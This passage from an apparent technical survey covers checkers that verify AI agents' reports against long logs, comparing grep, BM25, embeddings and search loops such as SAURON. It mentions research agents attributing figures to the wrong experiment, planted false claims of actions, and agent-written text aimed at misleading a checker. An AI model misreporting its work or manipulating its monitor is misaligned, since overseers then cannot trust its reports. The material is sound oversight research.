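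*LMEB* covers 22 datasets, including chat histories, novels, scientific papers and tool descriptions. None of its tasks is to find the events in one long agent run that support a claim. Across all the datasets, BM25 averaged 50.4 and the best embedding model 61.4. The gap was wider on chat histories, where BM25 scored 43.9 and the best embedding model 59.6. But on questions about past events, BM25 scored 66.1 and beat 21 of the 30 embedding models.

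The safest way to choose an embedding model is to test several on logs of the kind the checker will search, because size and general reputation are unreliable guides. On *LMEB*, a model with 435 million parameters averaged 57.9, ahead of one with 8 billion at 55.9. Scores on *LMEB* were only weakly correlated with those on a standard retrieval benchmark (r = 0.27).

Zhao, Hu and colleagues also let a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct the search. The model wrote `grep` commands, read the results, searched again if necessary and returned a ranked list. The test used LoCoMo, a set of long chat histories, with 840 questions that need one piece of evidence and 280 that need several. The table gives nDCG@10.

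| Method | One piece of evidence | Several pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 50.9 | 36.3 |
| Embeddings and a small reranker | 71.0 | 50.8 |
| `grep` directed by a model | 75.9 | 58.5 |

The search directed by a model ranked the evidence best, but it used an average of 80,300 tokens per question in the first group and 208,600 in the second. The average LoCoMo conversation is about 16,000 tokens long, so the model processed about 5 and 13 times as much text as in one full reading. For a log of 1.2 million tokens, these totals would be 7% and 17% of a full reading, although a longer log might also take more searches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active at a time, while the embedding model and reranker together have less than 1 billion active. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of `grep` from that of a much more capable model.

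Sen and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the search tool. They gave agents 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations between a user and an assistant. The agents searched the conversations with either `grep` or an embedding search that included reranking. The experiment used five models in four agent programs: Chronos, which the researchers had built, and the command-line programs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The search results went either directly into the model's context or into a file that the model had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as graded by GPT-4o.

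| Model and agent program | Embeddings, inline | `grep`, inline | Embeddings, file | `grep`, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
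| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |
| Average | 72.5 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 72.5 |

With inline results, `grep` beat embeddings in all ten pairs of model and program, by between 1.7 and 23.3 percentage points. With results in a file, embeddings won in five of the ten, and the average difference almost disappeared. Moving the results from inline to a file lowered GPT-5.4's score in Codex from 93.1% to 55.2% with the same search tool. Sen and colleagues suggest that models often fail at the extra steps of opening the file and using its contents. A simple precaution for a checker is to put retrieved passages directly into the judge's prompt.

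The `grep` results from Chronos partly reflect embedding search, because Chronos gave the model 15 passages from an embedding search at the start of every question, whichever tool the model could use afterwards. A program had also extracted dated events from the conversations and stored them as separate records, which made the conversations easier to search than raw text.

The questions also suit `grep`, because many are about a date, a count or a preference that someone stated explicitly. Sen and colleagues say that embeddings might do better where evidence is rarely literal. Even with `grep`, questions that draw on several sessions were harder. In Chronos, the five models answered 69.3% to 83.9% of these correctly, compared with 92.3% to 100% of questions about something the assistant had said in one session. The latency claim in the invented run resembles the harder questions, because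 checking it requires two measurements from different parts of the log.

In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant sessions. Each question came with the sessions that held the answer and enough others to make 5, 10, 20 or 30 in total, or with the full history of 39 to 66 sessions. All search results were inline. Neither `grep` nor embedding search was consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos did better with embeddings at every size except 30 sessions. In Claude Code, both Claude models did better with `grep` at every size, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI always did better with embeddings.

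Both experiments include the full history with inline results, but their scores for it differ. With `grep` in Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 55.2% of questions correctly in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. That difference is larger than any between `grep` and embeddings in the table, so the size of `grep`'s lead is uncertain. In the closer pairs, it is probably also uncertain whether `grep` leads at all.

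### Results on agent logs

AMA-Bench is more relevant to a checker because it uses agent logs. Zhao and colleagues wrote 2,496 questions about 208 runs, in which agents did tasks such as browsing websites, repairing software, querying databases and playing games. They tested the retrieval methods with the same model, Qwen3-32B, which answered each question from what the method returned. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, overall and for each of the four kinds of question.

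| Method | What happened and when | Causes | Changes of state | Condensed information | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33.0 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| Embeddings | 48.4 | 49.7 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| GraphRAG | 30.8 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| Whole log | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
| AMA-Agent | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 57.2 |

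GraphRAG extracts people, places, objects and actions from the log, links them in a graph, and gives the model graph entries instead of the original text. HippoRAG2 also builds a graph but uses it to choose passages. AMA-Agent is the researchers' own system.

In AMA-Bench, BM25 did worse than embeddings on every kind of question, whereas `grep` did better than embeddings on chat histories. These results are compatible because an agent with `grep` can try another word if the first finds nothing, but BM25 searched only once, using the question as its query. Compared with giving the model the whole log, BM25 scored 17 points lower and embeddings 10 points lower.

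However, most of these logs are short. Qwen3-32B has a window of 32,768 tokens, and the average log fits in four of the six kinds of task. If a log was too long, the program kept the beginning and end and cut the middle. In separate tests on simulated runs of up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy with the whole log fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's stayed fairly steady. The lead of full reading is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a log of 1.2 million tokens. The model also mattered, as GPT-5.2, with a window of 400,000 tokens, answered 72.3% of the questions from the whole log, more than any retrieval method achieved with Qwen3-32B.

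In Zhao and colleagues' simulated world of rooms and objects, failing to find evidence sometimes lowered accuracy more than losing detail when storing it. HippoRAG2's rewriting of the evidence lowered accuracy from 46% to 37%, and having to search for the evidence lowered it further, to 21%. With MemoryBank, which stores summaries, storage lowered accuracy more than search did. Its accuracy was 27% when it was given the right entries and 26% when it had to search for them.

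AMA-Agent addresses both problems with what Zhao and colleagues call a causality graph. For each step, a language model reads the previous output, the agent's action and the new output, then identifies the state of the environment, the objects involved and what led to what. The program records each state as a node. Directed links show which state led to another, and undirected links connect states to related objects. Each node also has an embedding.

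AMA-Agent first retrieves the five nodes whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and the model decides whether they are enough to answer it. If not, the model can follow links to neighbouring nodes or write a short program that searches for keywords and counts matches. In a sample of 200 questions, it followed links for 10.0% and used keyword search for 23.5%, typically to count something across the whole run.

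Replacing the graph with plain embeddings of the log lowered accuracy from 57% to 43%, and removing the two search tools instead lowered it to 44%. A checker could use such a graph for the claim about `test_cache_race`, because links from the agent's edits to later test results would help show whether a failure came before or after the first change.

However, a model has to process every step to build the graph, and the graph by design leaves out details treated as noise, such as page layout and routine error traces. The judge should therefore use the graph, like a summary, only to find the original events.

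DynaRev, a benchmark of web agents whose users change their requests partway through, uses keyword search in a more limited way. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, break each requirement into claims that a judge can check separately. If the user wanted hotels with free breakfast and the agent returned three, there is one claim for each hotel. The judge can settle some claims from the agent's answer alone. Others need evidence from the pages the agent visited, and for these the checker works as follows:

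1. It identifies the subject of the claim, such as the name of a hotel.
2. It examines the last page in the log and stops if that page is sufficient.
3. Otherwise, it goes to the point where the user made the request and looks for later pages that contain the subject's name.
4. The judge reads the matching pages in order and uses the first one that gives sufficient evidence.
5. If none does, the claim counts as unverified.

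Zhang and colleagues state that a keyword match only selects a page for the judge and is not itself evidence. For example, a page can name a hotel without mentioning breakfast. Searching the log only from the user's request onward avoids pages that the agent saw before the requirement existed.

Two features of DynaRev would need to change in a checker for coding agents. DynaRev counts a requirement as satisfied only if the judge verifies all its claims, so the agent could lose credit for correct work if a page gives the hotel a slightly different name. It also stops at the first sufficient page, which is unsafe for anything that changes during a run. The checker would have to search backwards from the end of the log to check the claim that all tests pass, and forwards from the start for `test_cache_race`.

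### When the number is there but means something else

Searching a log for an exact number shows whether the number is there, but not what it measured. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in papers written by AI research agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in science and computing, and the benchmark's publishers had released the files from every run. The evidence was therefore mostly result files and logs from the agents' experiments, rather than the record of the agents' own steps.

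The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were claims about results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 claims to the right result but could not do so for the other 53. Of those unsupported claims, 47 had numbers that appeared in the available files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample included extra claims that were likely to be traceable, so the researchers also estimated that, across all claims in these papers, about 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

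One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure came from the baseline. Another reported a standard deviation as an error. A third reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's duration in seconds.

A checker that accepted any claim whose number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. To show how easily numbers match by chance, the researchers made false claims by changing the last digits of the numbers in real ones. The files also contained 88% of these false numbers.

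Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around the number in the paper with those around it in the files. It first finds every entry that gives the claimed value after rounding, so that 0.0804 matches 8.04%. If $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

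Suppose the paper's words are "p99", "latency", "after" and "cache", and the entry's are "bench", "p99", "latency" and "ms". They share two of six distinct words, so the score is $2/(\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{4}) = 0.41$. The checker requires at least 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It accepts the claim only if the real value scores higher than all of them. This guards against files with so many similar numbers and labels that almost any value would have a plausible match.

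In one case, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, which scored 0.38, so the checker accepted the claim. In another, a paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not accept the claim. Both decisions matched the human labels.

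The table shows the effect of each test on the 211 claims.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Correctly accepted | Share of traceable claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 100% |
| The surrounding words also match | 103 | 95 | 60% |
| It also beats the false values | 85 | 78 | 49% |

Comparing the words removed most of the misattributed numbers. The test with false values did not improve precision on these claims, but it cut the share of invented numbers that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

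Embeddings were worse than shared words at matching a claim to its source. On 129 claims not used for tuning, the checker that matched shared words accepted 57, 51 of them correctly. A version that compared embeddings, tuned for similar precision, accepted 21, 20 of them correctly. Labels in result files are often strings such as `rel_l2_std`, where only "std" distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean. A general embedding model may give the two labels nearly the same embedding, and coding logs are full of similar names.

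A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had the opposite weakness. Given each claim with the three best-matching entries, it recognised 95% of the traceable claims among the 211 but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When it and the checker both accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases, so a system could use both and send disagreements to a person.

The checker's caution also led it to miss 80 traceable claims, out of 126 that it did not accept. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these 80. In 13, the checker had found the right entry but the score was too low, usually because a sentence with several numbers contained many words unrelated to any one of them. In 6, the false values matched equally well. In the other 18, the checker had ranked a different entry first.

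These figures come from one benchmark, and both people who labelled the claims were on the research team, though they agreed on 45 of the 48 claims that both labelled. The method would also need changes for a coding agent's report. It ignores whole numbers because most are counts, list positions or years, so it would skip 212, 840 and 310 in the invented report. To match 310 ms to the right benchmark run, a checker would have to compare the unit, percentile, load and step number as well as the value.

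## Letting a model direct the search

A single search is enough only if the checker knows in advance what to look for. To check the latency claim in the invented run, it may find the 310 ms result at step 3,902, read the command that produced it, and then need to search for that command to find the benchmark's first run. A checker can do this by having a language model search in a loop. The model queries the log, reads the result, and then either queries again or gives a verdict.

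### From fixed steps to a search loop

Early judges with search tools followed mostly fixed steps. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had three coding agents build 55 small AI applications and judged the results against 365 requirements. For each requirement, the judge maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, retrieves parts of the log, and decides whether the requirement was met. On the work of one agent, OpenHands, the judge agreed with the consensus of three human experts on about 90% of requirements, compared with 60% to 71% for an ordinary language-model judge.

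Most of this gain came from the files. With no tools, the judge agreed with the experts on 65.0% of requirements. Adding the map of the project raised agreement to 76.0%, reading files then raised it to 82.2%, and locating the right files raised it to 90.4%. Adding excerpts from the log barely changed the figure (90.2%), although logs helped with the other two agents. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but dropped it because one mistake led to others.

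The fixed steps worked poorly outside software. The same system scored an F1 of only 0.52 on the personal-assistant runs of Sanayei and colleagues, even though it had access to both the log and the final state. It marked as unmet 1,093 criteria that people had judged met.

The 2026 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes a range from prescribed workflows to searches in which each observation affects the next check. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), Dücker, Kumar and colleagues argue for the second approach because two criteria of the same kind can require different files and tools. Their checker, Gandalf, gives the model a terminal and a read-only view of the agent's work, and the model decides what to open. On 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, Gandalf had an F1 score of 0.864, while the best of three other checkers scored 0.852 at five times the cost.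 Gandalf inspects the agent's files and final message but not its log.

A search loop also needs a rule for stopping. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, the judge keeps a list of checks and returns "success" if all are satisfied, "failure" if any is violated, and "uncertain" otherwise. An "uncertain" verdict starts another round of checks, up to a fixed number of rounds. This rule works only if the list is complete. For example, a judge that finds a passing test run will stop too early unless its list also includes checking whether the agent edited the code afterwards.

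Where the search starts also matters. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failed coding runs, first has a model guess the cause from the test code and the error message. *TrajAudit* then hides parts of the log, and a second model unfolds them as needed, starting where the guess points. The second model has less to read this way, but a wrong guess could send it to the wrong part of the log.

### Treating the log as data for a program

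Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long text outside the model's context as a variable in a Python session. The model first sees only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reading more. It writes code, sees the beginning of whatever the code prints, and continues until it has an answer. The code can also call a language model on pieces of the text. For the claim about the migrations folder, it might look like this:

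```python
suspects = []
for i in range(0, len(steps), 50):
    suspects.append(ask_model(
        "Which of these steps could have changed a file in migrations/?",
        steps[i:i+50]))
```

On the invented log, this loop would make 80 calls of about 15,000 tokens each. Together they would cover the whole log, so the loop would save money only if a cheaper model answered the calls. But the main model's context would stay short, because it would receive only the answers it printed.

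The researchers tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls. One task was to answer research questions from 1,000 documents. Another was to label and count the entries in a list, and a third was to compare all pairs of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Research questions (6M to 11M tokens) | Counting (131K) | Comparing pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|
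| Whole text in the prompt | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text as a variable, no calls on pieces | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text as a variable, with calls on pieces | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero because the documents did not fit in its context window. Most of the benefit in finding a few facts among them came from keeping the text outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on this task when it had the documents in a file. Model calls on pieces of the text made more difference in the counting task, where nearly every entry affected the answer. Ruling out a change to the migrations folder is similar to the counting task.

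The cost varied widely. On the research questions, the method cost an average of $0.99 per question, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read the documents once. Across the tasks, the median run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole text. But a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average, so a checker that searches in a loop needs a budget.

### How SAURON investigates a claim

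SAURON, a checker by Sanayei and colleagues, limits both the size of each query and the length of the search. It judges whether criteria from a grading rubric are met, so a checker that applied this method to an agent's report would first have to turn each claim into a criterion, such as "the full test suite passes on the final code".

A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, with at most 12 in a group by default. It also writes a short summary of the run that suggests where to look. Each group goes to a separate investigator, a language model that receives the criteria, the summary, the user's request and part of the agent's final answer. The investigator uses queries to read the log and the final files, which stay outside its context.

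The investigator uses broad queries to search the log or list files for possible evidence, and targeted queries to read a particular event or value. A search returns 20 matches by default. Opening an event shows its first 6,000 characters, and the investigator can request more in pages of up to 20,000. It can also view an event with the three events on either side, each shortened to 400 characters. No response can exceed 24,000 characters.

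The budget depends on the number of criteria in the group, $n$. The default limits are as follows.

| Limit | Formula | 1 criterion | 4 criteria | 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | $\min(20 + 7.5n,\ 60)$ | 28 | 50 | 60 |
| Log searches | $20 + 10n$ | 30 | 60 | 140 |
| Log reads | $30 + 15n$ | 45 | 90 | 210 |
| Tokens | $250{,}000 + 150{,}000n$ | 400,000 | 850,000 | 2,050,000 |
| Minutes | $10 + 5n$ | 15 | 30 | 70 |

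Suppose the claim that all 212 tests pass is in a group of four with the claim about `test_cache_race` and two others that depend on test results. The investigator might proceed as follows:

1. It searches the log for "pytest". The word occurs in 600 calls, and the search shows only 20 matches.
2. It searches for "212 passed" instead. This finds event 8,042, the output of the final test run, and the agent's own report, which is not evidence for the claim.
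3. It opens event 8,042. The output is about 17,000 characters long, so the first 6,000 show some of the individual tests but not the total. The investigator requests the rest and finds 212 passes and no failures.
4. It opens event 8,041 and sees that the command was `pytest -v`, with no filter to leave out some of the tests.
5. It lists the calls to the edit tool. The last one is event 7,997, before the test run.
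6. A shell command could still have changed the code after the tests, so it reads the remaining 20 steps and finds none that did.

The investigator can base its verdict only on facts that SAURON has checked against the source. It submits each fact with a type and a locator. An ordinary program can check simple facts, such as the order of two events or a stored value. Other facts go to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call that receives only the proposed fact and the text at the locator, so a persuasive but mistaken argument from the investigator can't influence it. SAURON returns a rejected fact with a reason, and the investigator can correct it.

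For this claim, the investigator could submit five facts:

| Proposed fact | Locator | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran the test suite without a filter | Event 8,041 | Model |
| The output reports 212 passes and no failures | Event 8,042 | Model |
| The edit in event 7,997 came before the test run | Events 7,997 and 8,041 | Program |
| No command in these events changed the source code | Events 8,043 to 8,062 | Model |
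| No command in these events changed the source code | Events 8,063 to 8,082 | Model |

The last 20 steps are split between two facts because the faithfulness checker receives at most 12,000 characters, and the middle of anything longer is cut. The steps come to about 23,000 characters, so a command in the middle could be missing if the investigator submitted them together. The output in event 8,042 is also over the limit, but the checker would still receive the last line, which contains the total.

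The investigator then proposes a verdict, which SAURON accepts only if the verified facts support it. The result is a receipt that lists the verdict, the reasoning and each fact with its locator. The other three claims in the group can use the same facts, but each gets its own verdict.

SAURON has stricter rules for claims that something never happened, and it does not accept an empty search result as proof. A program can confirm that the agent never called a particular tool, but checking the claim about the migrations folder would still require comparing the starting and final states or reading the shell commands. When a group has at least eight criteria, another model call checks whether the evidence for a word such as "all" or "none" covers every case. Smaller groups don't get this check by default.

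A long search can cost more than reading the log once, because every turn sends the accumulated context to the model again. If the first prompt has $b$ tokens and each turn adds $q$, the total input for $m$ turns is

$$T = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}(b + jq) = mb + q\,\frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

If the first prompt is 3,000 tokens and the prompt grows by 1,500 tokens each turn, a 10-turn search uses 97,500 tokens, about 8% of the invented log. A 60-turn search would use 2.8 million, more than twice the log. Such a search would reach the token budget for a group of four after about 32 turns. Caching lowers the price of the text repeated in each prompt, and in one test about 80% of SAURON's input tokens came from the cache.

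### SAURON's results

On the personal-assistant runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96, while Gandalf and one other checker scored 0.92. SAURON cost $298 for all 100 runs, 23% less than Gandalf's $388. It scored higher than Gandalf with each of the eight models that Sanayei and colleagues tried. With the small GPT-5.6 Luna, SAURON scored 0.91 for $7.80, nearly matching Gandalf with Sol.

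SAURON led Gandalf by more on criteria about the agent's process (0.97 to 0.90) than on criteria about the outcome (0.96 to 0.93). This fits the fact that only SAURON could read the log. Gandalf still scored 0.90 on process, so the final state and the agent's answer often reveal what the agent did.

SAURON's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 65 cases. In 44 of them, it marked a criterion as unmet that people considered met, usually because it applied the wording too strictly. For example, it rejected "next billing May 22" because the criterion also gave the year. Only two of the 44 occurred because it ran out of budget. In 62 of the 65 cases, the verdicts differed over what the criterion meant, not over what the evidence showed.

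To test whether SAURON detects missing or false evidence, the researchers made 637 pairs of runs. In most pairs, one version contained a planted fault and the other did not. For example, they deleted a tool call from the log, added a claim about an action that never happened, or changed a saved value so that it no longer matched the report. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. When Gandalf also received the full log, it detected 74% with 7% false alarms, at 4.7 times the cost.

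A simpler judge, Autorubric, read the full log in one prompt and had no access to the saved state. It detected 84% of the faults with a 13% false alarm rate, a difference of 0.71, compared with 0.95 for SAURON. But much of its shortfall came from two of the 13 kinds of fault, both involving a conflict between the log and the saved state. Over the other 11, the published scores average about 0.94 for Autorubric and 0.95 for SAURON. When the log was short and contained the evidence, reading all of it worked about as well as searching it.

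SAURON did worst on faults in the order of events, where its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.69. Autorubric with the full log scored a perfect 1.00 on the same measure. Claims such as the one about `test_cache_race` carry a similar risk, because a search can find the right output and still miss where it falls in the sequence.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of SAURON and tested it on 860 criteria. The full system scored 0.96 on these.

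| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full SAURON |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Full log in the investigator's context | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No summary of the run | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No checks of proposed facts | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Each criterion investigated separately | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the log mattered most, partly because 354 of the 860 cases came from the planted-fault test, which depends heavily on the log. Placing the full log in context raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost, because the model received the log again on every turn and took more turns. Checking the proposed facts raised F1 by 0.03 and accounted for 40% of SAURON's cost. That expense may be justified for an audit, but perhaps not for a quick first pass over thousands of runs.

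These results come from much shorter logs than the invented one, which has about 8,000 events. The median run had 53 events and 20 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 produced all of the tested runs, doing one kind of work. Searching should save more on a long log, but it also has more chances to miss something, and the experiments don't measure how much accuracy it would lose. Text that an agent writes to influence its checker could also mislead the models inside SAURON.

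Results on TRAIL, a set of 148 logs in which people marked errors, better show how hard the task is. SAURON had to check each log for 21 kinds of error and locate any it found. On the larger part of the set, SAURON with GPT-5.6 Sol located 73% of the marked errors. TRAIL's own judge, which reads each log in one pass, located 55%, and Gandalf located 53%. On the software logs, SAURON located 43% of the marked errors and gave both the right place and the right kind for only 10%.

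SAURON cost two to three times as much as the other two on TRAIL, because ruling out a kind of error can require reading the whole log. A report with many claims that something never happened could be similarly expensive to check. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, SAURON still beat both of the others with Sol on every measure, at about half their cost.

Using several specialised judges can also improve on a single general judge. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, removed repeated messages from TRAIL logs and had specialised judges read what remained. One judge looked only at tool calls, and another at whether the agent followed its plan. On 59 logs, the specialised judges found 95% of the marked errors, while a single general judge found 55%. These percentages don't count false alarms, and the scoring differs from that of Sanayei and colleagues, so they can't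 show which system is better. The results do suggest that narrower questions help even without a search loop. But narrow questions alone don't explain SAURON's lead over Gandalf, because both received the same 21 criteria.

### Sending the judge back to unread evidence

A judge that controls its own search can stop too soon, leaving the rest of the log unread once it has a plausible answer and has seen nothing against it. Raj and colleagues propose a method called Continual Search that is meant to prevent this. They tested it on finding the cause of a failed run rather than on checking claims, but a checker can stop too early in the same way.

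The judge first investigates as usual and gives an answer. In the second turn, the prompt describes that answer as untested and tells the judge to read the record again from the start. In the third and fourth turns, the prompt lists the files the judge has not opened and tells it to open them all. The judge may then change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quote as evidence. The instructions vary with the kind of record. For example, if the whole log is in one file, the judge has to return to the parts it covered least.

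The researchers ran a control to separate the effect of reading more from that of having another turn. In the control, they used each later prompt only to tell the model to reconsider and reverify its current answer. Both versions continued from the same first answer. The table shows the scores after four turns, using each collection's own measure.

| Collection | Judge | First answer | Told to reconsider | Continual Search |
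|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench | Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| TELBench | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| AgentRx | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| AgentRx | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
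| Who&When | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who&When | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

MegaRCA-Mix, which Raj and colleagues built for this experiment, has the longest records. People marked the first error that mattered in each of its failed runs. On this collection, Continual Search helped Opus 4.8 far more than the instruction to reconsider did. GPT-5.5 gained just as much from the instruction as from Continual Search, so its result is no evidence that it needed the search prompts.

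An unread file can change a judge's verdict. In one case, an agent had to schedule an event, email a friend and respond to the friend's reply. It waited for the reply, received nothing and finished. From the agent's steps, the judge concluded that the wait had lasted only three seconds and blamed the agent for giving up. In the third turn, the judge opened a configuration file and a console log for the first time. They showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had sent no reply, so the judge correctly blamed the environment instead. If the agent had reported that it waited and received no answer, the judge's first conclusion would have contradicted a true claim.

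Opus 4.8 had opened an average of 70.5% of the files in each record by its first answer. Continual Search raised this to 98.5% by the fourth turn, and the instruction to reconsider raised it to 75.6%. The extra reading was especially useful for finding faults in the benchmark itself. Recall for these faults rose from 0.05 to 0.50 in the second turn, with no false alarms, but did not rise further in the third and fourth.

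The samples are small. With Opus 4.8, Continual Search beat reconsidering by the equivalent of six or seven of the 50 runs on MegaRCA-Mix, and by two of the 33 runs on TELBench. The results on TRAIL are more reliable, because the researchers repeated the experiment with Opus 4.8 and Continual Search did better in all four trials, by 0.021 to 0.064.

On the short logs of AgentRx and Who&When, Continual Search lowered the scores of both models. The judge had usually read nearly everything before its first answer, so later prompts led it to little new evidence. They mainly pressured it to change its answer, and it often switched from a correct one to a wrong one. A checker should therefore track what the judge has read and stop prompting it when nothing relevant is left to read.

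More surprisingly, the method did not help Opus 4.8 on the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix. That third has only about 17 runs, but they are the closest in size to the invented log. This may be because a judge could open a log of 1.2 million tokens, read only a few pages and still remove the file from its list of unopened evidence. For such logs, the checker would have to record which events the judge had seen.

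On TRAIL, making one judge read more worked better than asking several judges. Continual Search scored 0.543 at a cost of $3.43 per log. A majority vote over four separate answers from Opus 4.8 cost $6.52 per log and scored 0.430, lower than the 0.482 for a single answer. A panel of four different models scored 0.431.

Each new judge starts from the beginning and may stop at the same plausible answer as the others. A vote can also discard evidence that only one judge finds. If each of four judges independently has a 30% chance of finding a crucial passage, there is a 76% chance that at least one finds it, but only an 8% chance that three or more do, enough for a majority. A checker that runs several searches would do better to pool the passages and give them all to one judge.

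A checker would have to change some of the instructions for claims. Letting an answer move only to an earlier cause makes sense when looking for the first mistake in a run, but the evidence about a claim may come later than anything the judge has read. The checker could still require an exact quote but accept one from any part of the log. It would also need to be selective about the unread evidence it sends back, because telling the judge to open every unread event in the invented log would turn the search into a full reading.

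## How missed evidence becomes a false "unsupported" verdict

Even a judge that searches well will sometimes find no evidence for a claim. It then has to decide what the empty result means, which depends on why the search found nothing.

### Four reasons for an empty search

Suppose an agent reports that it ran the full test suite after its last edit, but the checker finds no such run. There are four possible explanations.

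| Reason | In this case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The event never happened | The agent made its last edit and stopped | A complete list of commands has no later test run |
| The log lacks the event | The recorder lost the command or cut its output | A truncation mark or a gap in the event numbers |
| Retrieval missed the event | The search returned five earlier runs of the suite | Another search, or a person, finds the run |
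| The judge misread the event | The judge saw the run but took it for an earlier one | The run is in the judge's prompt |

The claim is false only if the run never happened. If it did happen, the agent told the truth, and the "unsupported" verdict came from an error in recording, searching or judging.

One precaution is to forbid the judge from treating missing evidence as a contradiction. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic statements generated by a language model, tells its judge to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, and "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention the subject. Without this rule, a judge confuses the two cases and marks too many claims as false.

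The rule suits encyclopedias, which leave out most facts about the world, but it is too cautious for a complete log. If the recorder saved every command, and none of the commands after the last edit ran the tests, then a claim that the agent ran them after that edit is false. Before reaching this verdict, the checker must establish that the list of commands is complete and that the agent could not have run the tests another way, for example through a build script.

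### How the errors add up

Let $r$ be the probability that retrieval returns the evidence for a true claim, and $a$ the probability that the judge accepts the claim once it has that evidence. If the judge never accepts a claim without the evidence, the share of true claims that the checker marks "unsupported" is

$$e = 1 - ra.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $a = 0.97$, the false "unsupported" rate is 1 − 0.873, or 12.7%. Retrieval misses account for 10 of those 12.7 percentage points, so even a perfect judge would mark one true claim in ten as unsupported.

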